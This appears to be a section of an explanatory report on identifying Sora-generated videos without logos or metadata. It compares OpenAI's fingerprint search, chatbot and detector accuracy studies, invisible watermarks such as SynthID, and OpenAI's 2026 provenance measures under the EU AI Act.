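OpenAI could identify a Sora clip without its logo or C2PA metadata by looking it up among its own videos. Anyone else had to judge from the picture and sound, using a chatbot or a detector, and both made many mistakes. An invisible watermark would have given outsiders a more reliable signal, but Sora videos apparently never had one.

### OpenAI's internal search

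OpenAI described its search most clearly in the *Sora System Card* (2024), published with the first Sora. It called its approach to provenance "metadata, watermarks, and fingerprinting" and listed a "reverse video search tool" that helped its investigators assess whether Sora had made a video. The image and audio search tools it announced for Sora 2 built on that system.

OpenAI has not published the design, but a fingerprinting system generally stores a summary of each video's frames and soundtrack, called a soft hash, and looks for close matches to an unknown clip. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), explains that software computes a soft hash from a simplified, lower-resolution version of the content. Minor edits therefore leave the soft hash unchanged, though they would change the exact hash in a C2PA record. Erasing a small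 logo would probably not prevent a match, and deleting the metadata would make no difference because the fingerprint is not stored in the file.

The search can recognise only videos in the database. A clip with no match may be a real recording or may come from another company's generator. It is unclear whether the database included videos made through the API, since OpenAI promised the tools only for its own products in the Sora 2 system card.

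The Washington Post instead reported that OpenAI embedded invisible markers in Sora videos and could detect them "with high accuracy". The Post probably misread OpenAI, which used those words about its search tools. Those tools need no marker in the file, and the only invisible signal OpenAI named inside the file was the C2PA metadata. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists the company's earlier watermarks as visible ones in Sora and an audio one in Voice Engine, its speech generator.

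OpenAI gave no figure for the accuracy of the search, although it published figures for other parts of the first Sora's safety system. For example, its filter for deceptive election content caught 98.23 per cent of the deceptive test cases, and 88.80 per cent of the cases it flagged were deceptive. Lyu had pointed out that nobody outside the company could test the search. In 2024 OpenAI said it was interested in having outside organisations test the tool, but its launch documents for Sora 2 contain no such test.

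Young and colleagues conclude that fingerprinting is "not a viable path to high-confidence validation". Different videos can have the same soft hash, and an attacker can alter a video enough to change its hash. Storing hashes for every frame and soundtrack is also expensive. They recommend that a person review each possible match, and they consider the method valuable for high-stakes manual investigations. OpenAI used its search in a similar way.

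### Asking a chatbot

Many people who doubt a video ask a chatbot about it. In NewsGuard's *AI Fools Itself*, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) tested how well this works. They made 20 Sora videos of false claims, removed the watermarks with a free tool, and uploaded the versions with and without watermarks to Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. They asked each chatbot whether each video was real and whether it was AI-generated, for a total of 40 prompts per chatbot for each version.

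| Chatbot | Failures without the watermark | Failures with the watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 38 of 40 (95%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| ChatGPT | 37 of 40 (92.5%) | 3 of 40 (7.5%) |
| Gemini | 31 of 40 (78%) | 0 of 40 |

Some of the failures were refusals to answer, but many were confident wrong answers. ChatGPT and Gemini both said that news sources supported a fake video of an immigration officer arresting a six-year-old. Grok attributed one clip to "Sora News", a broadcaster that does not exist, even though the Sora logo was visible. ChatGPT admitted in only 2.5 per cent of tests that it could not detect AI content, compared with 10 per cent for Gemini and 13 per cent for Grok.

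The chatbots did far better with the watermark because they relied on it, and most of their correct answers cited it. Without it, they had little else to go on. OpenAI's spokesperson Niko Felix told Chomnalez and Marchl that ChatGPT "does not have the ability to determine whether content is AI-generated", but did not explain why it seldom tells users so. ChatGPT evidently had no access to OpenAI's internal search.

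NewsGuard's test included no real videos, so it did not measure how often the chatbots would call real footage fake. It also used only 20 videos, and two questions about the same video are not independent tests. The companies have since replaced the models behind all three chatbots, so the percentages describe the versions available in January 2026.

Gemini did better with images from Google's own generator. It recognised all five that NewsGuard gave it, even after the analysts removed the visible watermarks. Google puts an invisible watermark called SynthID in these images, and a spokesperson said the Gemini app could check for it. That probably explains the difference, although five images are a very small sample.

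### Detectors that had learned the logo

A specialised detector should do better than a general chatbot, since it is trained on examples of real and AI-generated video. But if most of the AI examples carry a logo, the detector may learn to recognise the logo instead of the flaws in the video. In *RobustSora*, Wang, Liu and Sun (2025) tested for this with 3,000 real videos and 3,500 AI videos from five generators, including 1,070 from Sora 2. They trained ten detectors on real videos and watermarked AI videos, then tested them on AI videos with the watermarks removed.

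All ten detectors caught a smaller share of AI videos, with drops of 3.7 to 9.4 percentage points. In a separate breakdown of four detectors, the drop was 11.1 to 13.8 points for Sora 2 videos, compared with 2.6 to 6.2 points for videos from Pika and Open-Sora 2. Wang and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the prominence of Sora 2's moving logo, which apparently makes it easy for detectors to rely on.

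Retouching can leave traces, which might have confused the detectors. To check this, the researchers ran a placebo test on six of them, retouching a patch of the same size elsewhere in the frame and leaving the watermark in place. Detection fell by 1.4 to 2.0 points, compared with 5.5 to 9.1 points when they removed the watermark, so most of the loss came from the missing watermark.

Wang and colleagues also put Sora 2 logos on real videos. Eight of the ten detectors became significantly worse at recognising these videos as real, by 6.4 to 9.0 points, and the other two showed no significant change. People had already added false Sora logos to real clips on social media, and these results suggest that such logos can mislead software as well as viewers.

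The researchers retrained the two strongest detectors with added examples of AI videos without watermarks and real videos with false watermarks. This recovered 3 to 4 points on both tests without making the detectors noticeably worse on ordinary videos.

Even so, the best detector would be hard to use on a social media feed. Called DuB3D-FF, it caught 69.3 per cent of AI videos after removal and correctly passed 86.4 per cent of real ones. Suppose a platform runs it on 1,000 clips, of which 100 are AI-generated and have lost their watermarks. The 10 per cent share is an assumption, but the results would be:

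- AI clips caught: 0.693 × 100 ≈ 69
- real clips wrongly flagged: (1 − 0.864) × 900 ≈ 122

Without the watermarks, the detector would catch 69 of the 100 AI-generated clips and wrongly flag 122 real ones, so 36 per cent of its 191 warnings would be right. With the watermarks intact, it would catch about 78 AI clips and wrongly flag the same number of real ones, so 39 per cent of its warnings would be right. Removing the watermark makes the detector worse, but the larger problem is that real videos outnumber AI videos, so even a moderate error rate produces many false accusations.

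Better detectors exist. Young and colleagues estimate that Microsoft's proprietary ones might be about 95 per cent accurate on content from known generators that nobody has altered to fool them. If that rate held for both real and AI videos, the same 1,000 clips would produce 95 correct warnings and 45 false ones. Young and colleagues also point out that people trust a detector more as it improves, so each remaining mistake can do more damage. They regard detectors as a last resort for media without provenance signals, and as the main defence against models whose makers add none, the case that worried Farid.

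### How an invisible watermark differs

An invisible watermark is a signal that the generator adds deliberately, unlike the accidental signs of AI that a detector looks for. An encoder makes slight changes to the pixels or sound, and a matching decoder finds the pattern later. There is no logo for a removal tool to paint over. Since the signal is part of the content, it can survive when a platform strips the metadata. Unlike fingerprinting, the method does not require the company to keep a summary of everything it generates.

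Viewers still depend on whoever controls the decoder to detect an invisible watermark. The watermark can hold little information, often just an identifier, and the decoder can miss a watermark or report one that is not there. Young and colleagues warn that sophisticated attackers can remove even the best invisible watermarks, and therefore consider California's standard for hidden disclosures technically unachievable. An attacker who works out the method can also forge the watermark on real media. A public decoder makes both removal and forgery easier, because attackers can use its results to learn how the watermark works.

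According to Wang and colleagues, every invisible video watermark tested in an earlier benchmark, VideoMarkBench, failed against attackers who had full knowledge of the system. Even ordinary compression could make the watermarks harder to read.

Removing an invisible watermark may leave detectable traces. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (Goonatilake and Ateniese, 2026) found that six removal methods for images all left traces that specially trained detectors could recognise at least 99 per cent of the time. The study did not test video.

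### What OpenAI changed in 2026

On 19 May 2026, less than a month after closing the Sora app, OpenAI announced three changes to its provenance system. It had joined C2PA's conformance programme, which certifies products that follow the standard, so that other companies could trust its signed records. It began adding Google's SynthID to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and the API. It also opened a preview of a website where anyone could check an image for C2PA records or SynthID.

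OpenAI extended SynthID and the checking tool to audio on 31 July, and let outside developers build the check into their own software. In October it began watermarking text. The system is called textGrain, and API customers anywhere can choose to use it, according to *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

OpenAI introduced the text watermark to comply with the EU's AI Act, which since 2 August 2026 has required companies to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read, as far as technically feasible. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of global revenue, whichever is higher. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with "significant limitations". Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*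 that the detector caught about 80 per cent of passages of 200 tokens (words or parts of words) when set to flag about 1 per cent of unmarked text by mistake. After a quarter of the words were changed, it caught only 17 per cent. OpenAI had never published even this much about its search for Sora videos.

OpenAI appears not to have added SynthID to Sora videos. Its May announcement lists only visible watermarks and Content Credentials for Sora, and its help page from about August lists provenance signals for images and audio but not for video. The technique was available, since Google already used SynthID on most of its AI-generated video, according to the Australian magazine Information Age. OpenAI may have seen little point in adding it to a product that was about to close. But developers could still make Sora videos through the API until 24 September, four months after OpenAI began putting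 SynthID in images.

The API also stayed open for more than seven weeks after the EU's marking duty took effect. The Washington Post had found in October 2025 that API videos carried neither the logo nor the metadata. If that was still true in August 2026, the videos probably had no machine-readable mark, though it is unclear how the duty applied to a service already on sale and about to close. OpenAI has committed under a voluntary EU code to extending its provenance measures to more kinds of content, but it dropped its video generator before extending them to video.

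### Why the checking tool may give no answer

If OpenAI's checking tool finds neither SynthID nor a C2PA record, that does not establish that the file is real, or even that it came from outside OpenAI. OpenAI gives several reasons why the tool might find no signal in a file made with its products. The file may predate the signals or come from a product that did not add them. A platform may have stripped the metadata, and compression, cropping or editing may have damaged the watermark. An audio clip may also be too short to check.

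This caution is justified, but the chatbots in NewsGuard's test did not show it. When ChatGPT found no sign of AI in one unmarked Sora clip, it told the analysts that the video did not appear to be AI-generated. Even a positive result from the checking tool only links the file to OpenAI's tools. It does not show who made the video, whether anyone has edited it since, or whether a caption describes it accurately.

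### Linking the watermark to the signed record

Young and colleagues argue that companies should link invisible watermarks to C2PA metadata, because the watermark can survive when the signed metadata is lost, and the metadata supplies the detail and proof that the watermark lacks. A checker could use the watermark to find a stored copy of the metadata, as in C2PA's own remedy for lost metadata, and then check the file against the hash in that copy.

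The researchers examined 60 combinations of results that a checker could get from metadata, watermarks and fingerprints. Twenty gave high confidence, all of which depended on a valid signed record whose hash matched the file. The record could be attached to the file or recovered through the watermark, but a watermark or fingerprint alone was never enough. Microsoft has an interest in this conclusion because it co-founded C2PA, whose chair, Andrew Jenks, co-wrote the report. But the reasoning does not depend on that interest, because only an exact hash can show that nobody has changed the file.

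Young and colleagues recommend that public tools display only high-confidence results. In their example, someone uses an AI tool to make a trivial edit to a real photograph, and the tool adds its watermark. A simple checker then reports that the picture is AI-generated, which helps anyone who wants to discredit it. The full record would show which part had changed. OpenAI now uses both signals on images, but its May announcement does not describe a watermark that leads back to a stored record.

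The proposal would have helped with Sora videos that lost only their metadata, if the platform left the rest of the file unchanged. It would have been less useful for videos whose logo someone had erased, because that changes the pixels. Even if the checker recovered the original record, the hash would no longer match. Under Microsoft's recommendation, investigators could still use that result as a lead, but ordinary viewers would not see it.
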